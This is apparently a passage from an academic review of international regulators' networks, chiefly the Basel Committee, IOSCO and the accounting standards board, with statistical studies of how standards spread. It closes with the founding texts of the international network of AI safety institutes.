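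Even a regulator's support for a strict standard can be hard to interpret. In David Singer's model, a regulator may seek an international standard so that it can tighten rules at home without putting its own banks at a disadvantage. Researchers therefore need to establish which firms would gain from a standard before treating support for it as a sign of independence. The same caution applies to Macey's claim about Japan. Japanese officials who mainly wanted more discretion should have welcomed limits that their banks opposed, while officials under the banks' influence should have bargained for easier terms.

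## Case histories of banking and securities regulators' networks

Both admirers and critics of regulators' networks cite the Basel Committee as evidence. Its history covers more than fifty years, so researchers can use the order of events to rule out some explanations of its successes and failures and make others more likely.

### From failed banks to shared supervision

In 1974, Bankhaus Herstatt, a small German bank that handled many currency trades, collapsed after heavy losses. When it closed, some banks had paid Herstatt their half of a currency trade but had not yet received the other half. Franklin National Bank of New York failed the same year, in what was then the largest bank failure in American history. According to the *History* published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, the two failures exposed weak supervision of banks' international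 business. They led the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of rich countries, to create the Basel Committee, which the BIS hosts. Because the founders were central bankers and not presidents or prime ministers, the committee's origin fits Slaughter's and Roger's theories better than Manulak and Snidal's.

The committee first met in February 1975 and took up supervision before capital. That year it issued the Concordat, which set out how a bank's home supervisor and the supervisors of the countries where it operated should share responsibility for its foreign branches and subsidiaries. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the members wanted to ensure that no bank escaped supervision. This was largely a coordination problem, because each supervisor gained from knowing who was supervising which office.

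In 1996, supervisors from outside the G10, including some from offshore financial centers, helped write a report on supervising banks across borders, which supervisors from 140 countries later endorsed. The Basel Committee's membership grew more slowly. The BIS's *History of the Basel Committee and Its Membership* (2001) lists thirteen countries, all in Europe or North America except Japan. The committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

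### The 1988 accord

In the early 1980s, several Latin American governments could not repay their debts to foreign banks. Committee members worried that the largest international banks had too little capital to absorb losses on such loans. Capital is mainly money that a bank's owners have put in or left in the business. The bank does not have to repay it, so losses reduce capital before they reach depositors.

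Banks whose home countries let them hold less capital could lend more cheaply than their foreign rivals, and the Basel Committee's members also wanted to remove this unfair advantage. They published a draft in December 1987, and the G10 governors approved the final accord in July 1988. It required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

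To find its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplied each asset by a percentage that reflected how risky the committee considered that type of asset. The following example applies the accord's weights to an imaginary bank.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a rich country's government | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Loans to businesses | 200 | 100% | 200 |
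| Total | 400 | | 250 |

Eight percent of 250 is 20, so the bank needs capital of 20 and can borrow the other 380 from depositors and investors. If it lost 20 on its loans, its owners' money would be gone, but the remaining assets would still cover its debts.

Under the formula, a bank could raise its ratio by adding capital, as the committee wanted, or by moving into assets with lower weights. If the bank in the example replaced 100 of business loans with government bonds, its risk-weighted assets would fall to 150 and its ratio would rise from 8 to 13.3 percent without any new capital. Another weakness was that a loan to a shaky company had the same weight as a loan to a sound one, so a bank could earn more interest by lending to the shaky company without holding more capital.

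Nearly every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the accord, including many that had no seat on the committee. In September 1993, the committee announced that all G10 banks with significant international business met the minimum capital ratio. The committee had written the standard itself, and banks could improve their ratios without raising capital. But Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a critic of the committee, also credits the accord with raising capital levels around the world in the early 1990s. His agreement makes the accord's early success one of the better-supported claims in the literature on networks.

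### Looser rules and banks' own models

According to Verdier's *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, the success did not last, as banks gradually persuaded national regulators to apply the accord more loosely and the committee could do almost nothing about it. An enforcement problem would produce this pattern.

Meanwhile, in an amendment of January 1996, the committee began to let banks use their internal models to calculate how much capital they needed against losses from trading shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. These models estimated "value at risk", a loss the bank expected to exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. Banks had to meet strict standards before using them.

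The revised accord of June 2004, known as Basel II, extended this approach to ordinary lending, subject to approval by each bank's supervisors. Supervisors were also to review each bank's capital as a whole, and banks had to publish more about their risks. The revision was meant to correct the crude weights of 1988, so that a loan to a shaky company would require more capital than a loan to a sound one.

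The change could greatly affect how much capital a bank needed. Suppose the imaginary bank's model weights its mortgages at 20 percent and its business loans at 40 percent. Its risk-weighted assets are then 20 + 80 = 100, and it needs capital of only 8, where the 1988 weights required 20. If its borrowers are that safe, the lower figure is reasonable. But the bank profits from holding less capital, so it has a reason to choose assumptions that make its loans look safe, and a supervisor may find it hard to prove those assumptions wrong.

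Verdier argues that banking interests drove Basel II. According to the BIS, the committee spent almost six years preparing it and consulted extensively with banks, supervisors, central banks and outside observers. Consultation alone does not show that the banks got the rules they wanted. Later events support Verdier more strongly, because the committee itself found "a worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets and eventually restricted their use of models.

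The 2008 financial crisis showed that banks had too much debt and too little cash, but Basel II was not solely responsible. Members adopted it at different speeds, and large American commercial banks were still following rules derived from the 1988 accord when the crisis began. Their weakness is therefore stronger evidence of lax supervision or flaws in the 1988 accord than of flaws in Basel II.

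### Basel III and the checks on implementation

In September 2010, the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee announced higher minimum capital standards, which became part of Basel III. G20 leaders endorsed the package at their Seoul summit that November. Political leaders had not been involved when the committee began, so the theory that best explains a network's origin may not explain its later work.

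Basel III required banks to meet more of their minimum capital requirement with common equity, the money of ordinary shareholders, which absorbs losses most reliably. Banks also had to build up an additional layer of equity and faced limits on dividends if they used part of it. They had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress without running short of cash.

Two other measures limited what a bank could gain from its own models. The leverage ratio ignores risk weights and requires capital of at least 3 percent of total assets. For the imaginary bank, that is 3 percent of 400, or 12, compared with the 8 its model produced. In 2017, the committee added an output floor, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If we keep the 1988 weights for simplicity, the floor is 72.5 percent of 250, or about 181, and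 the bank needs 8 percent of that, or 14.5, in capital. The bank can still gain from its model, but much less than before.

Since 2012, the committee has also published regular reports on which members have adopted its standards, and teams of supervisors from other countries have compared each member's rules with the Basel text. By 2016, these teams had reviewed the capital rules of every member, and many members corrected their rules during the reviews. Verdier had written in 2009 that networks could not monitor their members. The reviews partly fill that gap and, in terms of the enforcement game, raise the chance of detecting a breach.

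The reviews carry no penalties, however. In 2014, reviewers judged the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU still kept some of its departures from the standard, such as lower requirements for loans to small businesses. The reviews also compare written rules, so a country that copies the standard exactly can score well even if its supervisors accept whatever a bank's model produces.

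Governments have been slow to apply the 2017 reforms, which the committee originally wanted in force by January 2022. The EU began applying most of them on January 1, 2025, but it postponed the part on trading risks, first to 2026 and then to 2027. In January 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority delayed its version by a year, to January 1, 2027. U.S. bank regulators proposed rules in July 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. Banks campaigned against the proposal, and the regulators had not issued a final rule by the start of 2026.

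The British regulator said it delayed because it wanted to see what the United States would do, and the European Commission also cited competition with foreign banks when it postponed the trading rules. Neither wanted to be strict alone, but both postponed the reforms openly rather than promising strictness and quietly applying the rules loosely.

Countries outside the committee have had their own reasons for adopting its standards. *Key findings*, from a study of developing countries by Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, identifies regulators, politicians and domestic banks as the main actors. Politicians may hope to attract foreign investors, regulators may regard the standards as best practice, and banks that want to expand abroad may value the reputation. The study found less direct pressure from global banks, the World Bank and the IMF than earlier scholars had assumed, with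 important exceptions.

### Three networks and five aims

Verdier compared the Basel Committee with IOSCO and the International Competition Network. He explained in *Response to D. Zaring* (2009), on the law blog Opinio Juris, that he deliberately chose networks other scholars considered successful. If even these had trouble with distribution and enforcement, that would strengthen his case against scholars who expect networks to succeed almost everywhere, but the three are not necessarily typical. All of them regulate business, where a rule can cost firms a great deal of money, and a network of environmental inspectors might face much milder conflicts. Verdier also left out networks that help carry out European directives and those made up mainly of experts who are not regulators.

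In securities, Verdier found that regulators in developed markets cooperated well against fraud because they all wanted to catch the offenders. Cooperation with lightly regulated offshore financial centers was harder. Powerful countries pressured these centers through the OECD and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Many of the centers later signed IOSCO's memorandum, so a case history that ends in 2009 may understate what the network achieved, or may predate the effects of the pressure.

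Competition authorities had the most success with procedure. When a merger needs approval in several countries, the companies and the authorities all gain from compatible forms and timetables, and the International Competition Network helped to reduce inconsistencies and delays. The authorities found it harder to agree on what the law should forbid. Zaring (2009), in *What Makes Networks Effective*, mentions that the European Union fined Microsoft heavily for conduct that American regulators considered consistent with their own antitrust law. It is difficult to know how much the network contributed to the procedural success, because American and European authorities had been cooperating under a bilateral agreement for about a decade before the network existed.

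In his 2013 article, Verdier looked beyond individual networks and compared five aims that financial regulators had pursued together before the 2008 crisis.

| Aim | Record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Help one another supervise firms and enforce the law | Largely successful | The Concordat and IOSCO's memorandum |
| Remove barriers to cross-border finance by aligning rules | Largely successful | International accounting standards |
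| Raise standards where domestic opposition is strong | Many setbacks | Offshore centers, and developing Asian countries after the crisis of the late 1990s |
| Keep safety standards high everywhere | Little lasting success | The 1988 accord, which was later weakened |
| Prevent countries from making a shared problem worse by acting alone | General failure | No effective way to wind up a failed international bank |

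The last row covers the failure of a bank with offices in many countries. Each government tends to seize the assets within its reach to pay local creditors, even though an orderly sale of the whole bank might leave more for everyone.

Verdier argues that a joint initiative usually succeeded when at least one of three groups (regulators, the financial industry and the governments of the great powers) strongly supported it and the others did not object. This explains why information-sharing did better than capital rules, which banks had reason to resist. The argument would be more convincing if someone recorded each group's position before the outcome was known. Otherwise, it is easy to infer from a failure that one of the groups objected.

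### The case for the networks

Legal scholar David Zaring, who later wrote about American administrative law and the Basel standards, answered Verdier in the same Opinio Juris symposium. He called himself a defender of networks and listed bank capital, accounting standards and mutual recognition in drug regulation among their achievements. Under mutual recognition, one country's regulator accepts another's work, so a company does not have to satisfy both separately.

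Zaring agreed that Basel members complied well at first, that the United States later became uncooperative, and that the revised accord promised to help American banks, and possibly European ones, more than others. But he gave more weight to the early success. He also thought Verdier should have asked whether networks fail more often than other international institutions, since countries sometimes ignore treaties too. He considered the United Nations and the International Court of Justice slow and frequently inactive.

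He also defended coordination as an achievement in its own right. People sign contracts because both sides expect to benefit, and no one thinks less of a contract for that reason. Specialists may notice opportunities for such agreements that diplomats at a summit would miss.

Verdier replied that comparing networks' success rate with that of other institutions was extremely difficult and would resolve little. He wanted to know which kind of institution suited which problem. He did not object to coordination, but he feared that people who expected more from networks would overlook what problems of distribution and enforcement require, such as more formal rules and tighter limits on national freedom.

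The two scholars therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about what to compare the networks with. Better historical research would not resolve this, because a fair comparison would need a treaty organization and a network that had tried to solve the same problem under similar conditions. Such pairs are rare, partly because regulators often form networks where governments have failed to agree on a treaty.

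Zaring conceded that the Basel Committee, IOSCO and other economic networks had offered almost no international response to the 2008 crisis, and that the G20 had taken the lead. He concluded that networks deserved only qualified praise. His description is slightly too harsh on the Basel Committee, which published principles for managing banks' cash needs in September 2008, the month the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. But new principles could do little for banks that were already running out of cash.

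### One agency in several networks

In the 2009 paper that mentions the Microsoft case, Zaring studied the international work of a single agency, the SEC, to find out why some networks succeed and others fail. Comparing networks is difficult because their members have different powers and ideas of success. An antitrust authority may be content with faster merger reviews, while a bank supervisor wants stricter rules abroad. A single agency's goals and legal powers stay roughly the same across its networks, so differences in results are more likely to come from the networks.

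Zaring examined IOSCO, the International Accounting Standards Board, the Financial Action Task Force, the Financial Stability Forum together with the smaller, related Joint Forum, and a new board that oversees auditing standards. He divided networks into social and economic ones. Members of a social network cooperate because they know one another and find it useful, and they can easily leave or ignore the others. Leaving an economic network puts a member at a disadvantage because so many others use the common standard.

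One commentator considered the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) a social network. Its main achievement was cooperation on enforcement, but its memorandum contained only vague commitments, set no penalties for regulators that failed to help, and left each regulator free to set its own priorities. In 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) temporarily banned short selling of financial companies' shares. It coordinated the ban with regulators in Britain, Australia, Taiwan and Pakistan, but not through IOSCO.

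The accounting board was Zaring's example of an economic network. In the late 1980s, American opposition ended IOSCO's own attempt to write common accounting standards. The board, a private body that accountants' associations had founded in 1973, carried on with little help from the SEC. In 2005, the European Union adopted the board's International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Australia, Hong Kong and South Africa made similar decisions, and more than 100 countries soon required or permitted the standards. The SEC then agreed to accept IFRS accounts from foreign companies without requiring conversion to the American system. Zaring concluded that staying outside the network had become too expensive.

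Later events support this conclusion less well. According to *Political Ideology Shapes Reporting Regulation* (Becker, 2025), about 160 countries now use IFRS, but the SEC's commissioners have disagreed about whether to let American companies use them, with Democrats more reluctant to move away from the American system. Oxford Law Blogs (2022) described the United States as the only developed country that had not adopted the standards. The disadvantages of being different were apparently great enough to change how the SEC treated foreign companies, but not its rules for domestic ones.

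Comparing the same agency in two networks also leaves other differences between them. Accounting standards become more useful as more countries adopt them, whatever body writes them, while a promise to help with investigations benefits less from identical rules. The difference in subject matter may therefore explain the contrast better than the design of the networks does. The European Union's decision was also binding law in a very large market, and IOSCO's memorandum never had such backing. Finally, the SEC is unusually powerful, so its experience may be a poor guide to what a small regulator gains from the same networks.

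Zaring suggested that small, exclusive networks with precise technical rules might do best. He also proposed testing such ideas on a larger scale by measuring how closely the texts of members' national rules match a network's standards. This would measure success better than counting members, but like the Basel reviews, it would assess the texts of rules and not what supervisors do.

### Regulators, ministries and private bodies

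The accounting board succeeded where IOSCO had failed, which raises the possibility that standards spread differently depending on who writes them. Gadinis explored this in *Three Pathways to Global Standards* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2015) by comparing the accounting board's standards, written by a private network, with IOSCO's memorandum, written by a network of regulators, and the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations on money laundering, written by a network of ministries. According to Ginsburg's summary in *Introduction to Symposium on Stavros Gadinis*, private networks depend on markets, regulators' networks on expertise, and ministry networks on the political concerns of their governments.

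Gadinis combined case studies with data on when each country adopted each standard, starting in 1980 for accounting, 1990 for money laundering and 2002 for the memorandum. For every country and year, he measured how many of the countries likely to influence it had already adopted the standard. For example, if a country's exporters compete mainly with those of country A (weight 0.7) and less with those of country B (weight 0.3), the measure is 0.7 when only A has adopted the standard and 1 when both have. He built similar measures from ratings of government effectiveness and from military alliances, then tested which measures predicted adoption in later years.

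According to Stephan's *Standards, Networks, and the Political Economy of International Lawmaking*, private standards spread through market competition, regulators succeed when they cooperate with true peers, and ministries use their states' power. The last finding agrees with Verdier's account of offshore centers. Ministries can also make stronger threats than regulators can. In 2013, for example, the task force's Caribbean affiliate called for countermeasures against Belize and Guyana, which had not fixed weaknesses in their controls on money laundering.

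If Gadinis is right, a network of regulators should attract capable agencies first and struggle to win over governments that lack the capacity or the will to regulate. But he studied only one standard from each type of network, so his comparison can't separate the effect of the network type from that of the subject. For example, fighting money laundering might require pressure even if regulators led the effort, because some countries profit from it.

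Gadinis anticipated this objection. He pointed out that different kinds of bodies had worked on the same subjects, which suggested to him that a subject does not require a particular kind of network. Stephan drew the opposite conclusion from this history, reasoning that if several bodies tried and only one succeeded, the nature of the problem may have favored that one. He also doubted that a group of ministries was a network at all, since ministers speak for the whole state, as they do in a treaty organization.

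In *Enter the Fox*, Ahdieh (2015) questioned the boundaries between the three types. Securities regulators also compete for influence, and some members are more powerful than others in every kind of network. Ahdieh found some confirmation bias in the case studies and recommended that scholars describe a network closely before applying a hypothesis to it.

Stephan's most serious criticism, which applies to nearly all the case histories, is that Gadinis studied three standards that many countries eventually adopted and none that failed. Stephan compared this to a mistake in research on share prices. Economists who looked only at the United States and Britain overestimated the returns that investors could expect, because neither country had lost its whole stock market to war or revolution. When they added countries such as Russia and Germany, the estimate fell.

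Failed projects are hard to find, but some have left records. IOSCO's abandoned accounting standards are a promising case to study because the same organization later succeeded with its memorandum. Comparing the two projects closely could show whether the subject, US opposition or the network's design explains the different outcomes.

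## Statistical studies of membership and policy adoption

A case history can show how one country adopted a standard, but not how common regulators' networks are or whether their members behave differently from similar countries outside them. To study these questions, researchers have counted networks and compared when countries joined them with when they changed their laws.

### Counting networks

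Abbott, Kauffmann and Lee compared the fields, members, internal organization and regulatory work of 144 networks in the OECD's *The contribution of trans-governmental networks of regulators to international regulatory co-operation* (2018). They also examined three networks with very different structures: the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, an Asian working party on medical devices, and a council that aligns technical requirements for medicines.

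The figure of 144 is probably a minimum. The OECD has said that these networks are multiplying fast and that a complete list would be hard to draw up. Its definition is also broad, covering any loosely structured ties between specialist officials that develop through frequent contact, including contact under a memorandum of understanding. A researcher who counted every pair of agencies with a memorandum would get a far larger number than one who counted only named committees with membership lists.

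Figures for growth over time often describe informal intergovernmental organizations such as the G20. Manulak and Snidal report that these rose in number from 27 in 1990 to more than 140, while formal organizations rose only from 320 to 340. Their data come from Vabulas and Snidal (2020). That paper, *Cooperation under Autonomy*, counts groups of at least three states whose high-level representatives meet repeatedly without a treaty or a secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal deliberately left out networks of lower-level officials who deal mainly with technical questions, so the increase provides little direct evidence about regulators.

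Vabulas and Snidal found 149 organizations that governments had created since 1815. Of these, 19 had ended without a replacement and 36 had acquired a treaty, a secretariat or both, which left 94 still fully informal in 2017. The figure of "more than 140" therefore appears to be the number ever created, and a count of those still operating informally would be about a third lower.

Counts from different years may also disagree because researchers later find old organizations they had missed. Vabulas and Snidal added some of these when they searched much more widely after publishing a smaller data set in 2013. Their total grew even though they removed one category, groups of countries that bargain together inside a treaty organization. They also warn that their search favored bodies with a strong internet presence, which probably makes recent growth look somewhat steeper than it was.

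Roger and Rowan (2023), in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, used a broader definition and found that informal bodies make up a third of all operating international organizations. They included any state-led organization with a non-binding founding agreement, even if it has a secretariat or was created by agencies rather than ministers. They counted 260 such organizations founded since 1925. But they too excluded most transgovernmental networks, because these usually lack clear membership criteria and rules for making decisions.

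Regulators' networks may have grown along with these other bodies. *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance* groups them together because governments can create, change and leave all of them more easily than a treaty organization. If that ease explains the growth of informal organizations, it should have encouraged regulators to form networks too. However, such bodies can also easily continue to exist on paper. Vabulas and Snidal usually treated an organization as dead only after ten years without activity, so even a careful count can include some that are inactive.

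### Which countries join

Counts of members raise a different problem, because countries do not join networks at random. Bach and Newman (2014), in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*, studied which jurisdictions joined the international networks for securities and insurance regulation. Jurisdictions were much more likely to join if they had an independent regulatory agency or if the industry made up a large share of their economy.

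The first result fits Roger's theory about independent agencies, although he was not explaining who joins existing organizations. The second fits the idea that governments join when they have more business to gain or protect. Neither result establishes which came first, since a government might make its regulator independent in order to join, or do both as part of one reform.

Selection of this kind can make a network look effective when it has no effect. Suppose that 40 of 100 countries are already drafting a law against insider trading, which is trading on confidential information about a company. Of these countries, 80 percent will pass the law whether or not they join a network, compared with 20 percent of the other 60. Suppose also that 30 of the drafting countries and 15 of the others sign a memorandum with a large foreign regulator.

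Of the 45 countries that sign, 24 + 3 = 27 pass the law, or 60 percent. Of the 55 that do not sign, 8 + 9 = 17 pass it, or 31 percent. The memorandum has no effect in this example, but a simple comparison would suggest that signing nearly doubles the chance of a new law. A researcher who knew which governments were already drafting a law could compare signers and non-signers within each group and would find no difference, but plans for reform are much harder to observe than signatures.

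### Passing insider-trading laws and enforcing them

The best-known statistical evidence on networks' effects comes from Bach and Newman's *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (2010), which examined insider-trading rules in 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. It found that countries with direct ties to powerful regulators were more likely to adopt the rules, while IOSCO members were more likely to enforce rules they had recently adopted.

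The results may differ because passing a law takes political will, while enforcing it takes investigators who know how to trace suspicious trades. A powerful regulator can encourage a government to pass a law by offering help, training or easier access to its market, and IOSCO brings together officials who investigate such trades. If so, the first result supports Raustiala's account of regulatory export and the second supports Slaughter's claim that networks train weaker agencies. But a government might join IOSCO and prosecute offenders because it takes financial regulation seriously, especially if it has an independent agency.

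Another explanation for the spread of these laws gives networks no special role. *The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* uses event history analysis, which estimates how conditions change the chance that a country without a law will adopt one at a given time. It attributes the pattern of adoption and enforcement mainly to growing competition for investment capital, combined with differences in countries' electoral laws. Competition for capital could also lead a regulator to seek closer ties with the authorities in large financial centers, so researchers have to measure that competition well before they can credit the ties with spreading the laws.

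Pierre-Hugues Verdier accepted that regulators cooperate well against fraud, so the changes would not contradict his argument even if the network caused them. The result on enforcement weakens the suspicion that IOSCO's members adopt rules only for show, though "enforcement" can mean anything from one prosecution to a well-staffed program.

### Do regulators follow their partners?

Members signed IOSCO's multilateral memorandum at very different times, with Portugal's regulator signing in 2002 and Argentina's in 2014. Van der Heijden and Schalk (2019), in *Network relationships and standard adoption*, asked whether a regulator's contacts could explain when it signed. They studied 104 of the 109 agencies that had signed by 2016, leaving out two regional bodies from Africa, two Japanese ministries and the American derivatives regulator.

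They treated two agencies as partners if they had a bilateral MOU, since negotiating one takes considerable contact. To find the MOUs, they searched agencies' websites, annual reports and press releases. When only one agency reported an agreement, they counted it only if they could find the signed text or other documents. The number of partnerships rose from 300 in 2002 to 663 in 2015, so the average agency went from about 6 partners to nearly 13.

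Van der Heijden and Schalk tested two ideas about how partners might affect when an agency signs. If regulators learn from their partners or want to keep their good opinion, an agency should sign sooner when a larger share of its partners has signed. If powerful agencies use their position to press others, it should matter more whether the partners that have signed are central, meaning they have many partners of their own.

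An agency may sign the multilateral agreement because its partners have, but it may also choose its partners partly by whether they have signed. The two scholars therefore used a stochastic actor-oriented model, which estimates both processes together from one year to the next. A method that assumed fixed partnerships would have missed the effect of signing on the choice of partners. In 2002–07, for instance, agencies were less likely to make a bilateral agreement with a regulator that had already joined the multilateral one, presumably because they had less need for a separate agreement.

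For the share of partners that had signed, the model gives a coefficient, b. A rise of s in that share multiplies an agency's rate of signing by approximately:

e^(b × s)

In 2002–07, b was 2.117. Suppose an agency has ten partners, two of which have signed, and then five more sign. The share rises from 0.2 to 0.7, so s is 0.5 and the multiplier is e^1.06, or about 2.9. A 5 percent chance that the agency signs in the coming year would become about 14 percent. Only the share counts in this calculation, so one new signature among two partners has the same effect as five among ten.

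The next table shows the same calculation for all three periods. The last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Period | Agencies that had signed, start and end | Coefficient (standard error) | Effect on the signing rate if the share rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–07 | 7 and 43 | 2.117 (0.954) | × 2.9 (1.1 to 7.3) |
| 2007–11 | 43 and 76 | 3.328 (1.292) | × 5.3 (1.5 to 19) |
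| 2011–15 | 76 and 101 | −1.402 (0.841) | × 0.5 (0.2 to 1.1) |

In the first two periods, agencies whose partners had signed were quicker to sign, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. In 2002–07 it could have been anywhere from negligible to more than sevenfold. Van der Heijden and Schalk suggest that regulators relied more on their partners during the financial crisis because they were unsure what to do. The larger coefficient for 2007–11 is weak evidence for this, since the ranges for the first two periods overlap almost entirely. The change after 2011 is much clearer.

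In 2002–07, the size of a country's economy, its EU membership and the length of time its regulator had been independent had no significant effect on when the regulator signed. Because all 104 agencies in the sample eventually signed, the study can show what made regulators sign earlier or later, but not what made some refuse. Its results therefore do not contradict the finding that independent agencies are more likely to join networks.

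### Influence, power and shared causes

The centrality of an agency's partners had no significant effect in any period. Van der Heijden and Schalk conclude that the memorandum spread more through learning and imitation than through pressure from powerful agencies. This appears to conflict with Bach and Newman's finding that ties to powerful regulators predicted the adoption of insider-trading rules.

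The two studies measure different things, however. Van der Heijden and Schalk treat an agency as central if it has many bilateral agreements. This is a poor measure of power, because the regulator of a very large market can put pressure on others with only a few agreements, and the regulator of a small market may have signed dozens. The two measures of influence are also harder to separate because both rise when a well-connected partner signs. The outcomes differ too, and a dominant agency may press for a foreign law that resembles its own but care less about exactly when a small country joins an information-sharing scheme.

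Different regulators can also lead on different subjects. Helleiner, DiLeo and van 't Klooster (2025) studied how eight central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System in 2017. French authorities led the effort and worked closely with Dutch, British and Chinese colleagues while the United States was giving up its leadership on climate change. The article is a case study, but it suggests that statistical work should measure regulators' influence on the specific subject being studied. Ties to American agencies would be a misleading measure of influence in such a network.

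Partners may sign at similar times for reasons other than imitation. Agencies in the same region are more likely to have agreements with one another, and they may also face the same pressures. For example, if several neighboring countries revised their securities laws on the advice of the same consultants, their regulators could all sign within a few years without imitating one another. Van der Heijden and Schalk controlled for region when they estimated which agencies became partners, but when they estimated which agencies signed, they controlled for EU membership and not for other regions.

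The date of a signature is also an imperfect sign of when a regulator decided to follow its partners, because a regulator can sign only if it has the necessary powers under domestic law. In a 2007 IOSCO report, regulators in emerging markets mostly supported the memorandum but had difficulty meeting its conditions, and a report the next year found that many still needed new legal powers. Partners could help by explaining which laws to change and how to prepare an application, but they had much less influence over a parliament with other priorities.

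### When IOSCO raised the cost of staying out

Some regulators signed under pressure from the network. IOSCO set a 2010 deadline for all members to sign and threatened to make membership conditional on signing. In 2013 it created a watch list of members that had not signed. During 2014 it gradually took away their leadership positions, committee places and votes.

IOSCO's measures show that a network without a treaty can penalize members if they value what it can withhold, despite Verdier's doubts about enforcement. But IOSCO punished regulators for not signing, which is much easier to detect than signing and then answering requests slowly.

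According to van der Heijden and Schalk, this pressure may explain why partners no longer made a difference after 2011. A regulator that stands to lose its vote has a reason to sign regardless of what its partners do. The timing only partly supports this explanation. Fifteen agencies in the sample signed in 2012, before the watch list existed, and only ten signed in the following three years. The 2012 group may have been responding to the earlier threat or expecting tougher measures, or they may have obtained the laws they needed.

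There are also statistical reasons to expect a weaker result. By 2011, 76 of the 104 agencies had signed, and many of the remaining 28 must have had partners that had mostly signed already. When nearly every agency has a high share of partners that have signed, the effect of that share is hard to estimate. Bilateral agreements may also have become a poorer measure of contact, because regulators that had joined the multilateral memorandum had less reason to sign bilateral agreements with each other.

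In this last period, each additional partner, whether or not it had signed, multiplied an agency's rate of signing by e^0.274, an increase of about 32 percent. Agencies with many partners probably had more cross-border cases and therefore more use for the memorandum, which would mean they signed out of practical need rather than because they were persuaded. Agencies in more IOSCO working groups signed at a lower rate after 2011, probably because most of the active ones had signed years before.

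### Harder standards and other fields

Van der Heijden and Schalk describe signing the memorandum as close to a most-likely case for network influence, because it required fewer adjustments than capital rules and had milder consequences for domestic markets. If partners had made no difference to signing, we would have little reason to expect them to matter for a standard that costs banks a great deal of money. The positive result is much weaker evidence that they do matter for such a standard.

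*Regulatory Convergence in the Financial Periphery*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*, examines the adoption of a more demanding standard, Basel II, in more than 90 jurisdictions. It identifies four international links that influenced the decision: networks of regulators, banks' foreign operations, competition for capital and ties to investors. This is some evidence that networks matter for capital rules too, but they operate alongside commercial pressures that may push in the same direction.

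The date on which a country adopts Basel II also reveals little about how strictly its supervisors apply it. The use of IOSCO's memorandum is easier to study because IOSCO records how often its members use it. Members made many requests for information and reported non-compliance fairly rarely, so many signatories evidently put the memorandum into practice. However, the number of complaints can understate non-compliance, because an agency that expects to need another regulator's help again may prefer not to report a slow reply. Researchers could learn more from the share of requests that each regulator answered and how long it took to reply.

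All these studies of adoption concern finance, where standards are easy to date and researchers can often find good records. Financial regulators may also have unusually strong reasons to cooperate, because money crosses borders easily and large markets give a few agencies great influence. Drug and medical-device regulators would make a useful comparison. They have their own networks, two of which Abbott, Kauffmann and Lee describe, and a researcher could record when each agency adopted a common technical guideline. The study would need to include agencies that never adopted the guideline, to explain refusal as well as delay.

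## What the AI institutes' network has agreed and done

It is too early for a statistical study of the AI institutes' network. The network has had the same ten members since November 2024, and they finished their first guidance document only in July 2026, so researchers cannot yet compare early adopters with late ones. The evidence is mainly the texts that the members or their governments have agreed on and the reports of the members' joint tests.

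### The memorandum of April 2024 and the Seoul statement

The American and British governments linked their institutes first. On April 1, 2024, Michelle Donelan, the British science secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding, as Donelan reported in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). Cabinet members made the agreement, although the institutes were to carry it out.

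According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluating AI models, test at least one publicly accessible model together, collaborate on research and explore exchanges of staff. They also intend to share information across all their work, as far as national laws, regulations and contracts permit. The limit set by contracts could matter a great deal, because an institute that examines an unreleased model may have promised the developer confidentiality. Testing a public model together avoids this problem. The summary includes no deadline, no budget and no procedure for requesting information or refusing a request, so the institutes are free to decide how much to do.

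Seven weeks later, leaders at a summit in Seoul widened the plan. They represented Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Union. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), they declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and listed steps they might take, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents and creating evaluations together.

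The leaders did not name the network's members, set a date for starting it or promise to create an institute at home. In a press release the same day, the UK government said the agreement had "committed nations to work together" to launch a network, which is stronger wording than the leaders used. The leaders' involvement matters for the theories because some scholars expect a summit statement to come before the agencies' work.

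### The first meeting, in San Francisco

The network began in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya became a member although it had not been part of the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had supported the statement but did not become separate members.

This time the institutes and equivalent government offices made the agreement in their own names. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), they call themselves technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions. They planned to cooperate in four areas:

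- Research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, including sharing the most relevant results.
- Testing, with the aim of common best practices and possibly through joint exercises.
- Guidance, meaning shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- Inclusion of countries at all levels of development, by giving them information and technical tools.

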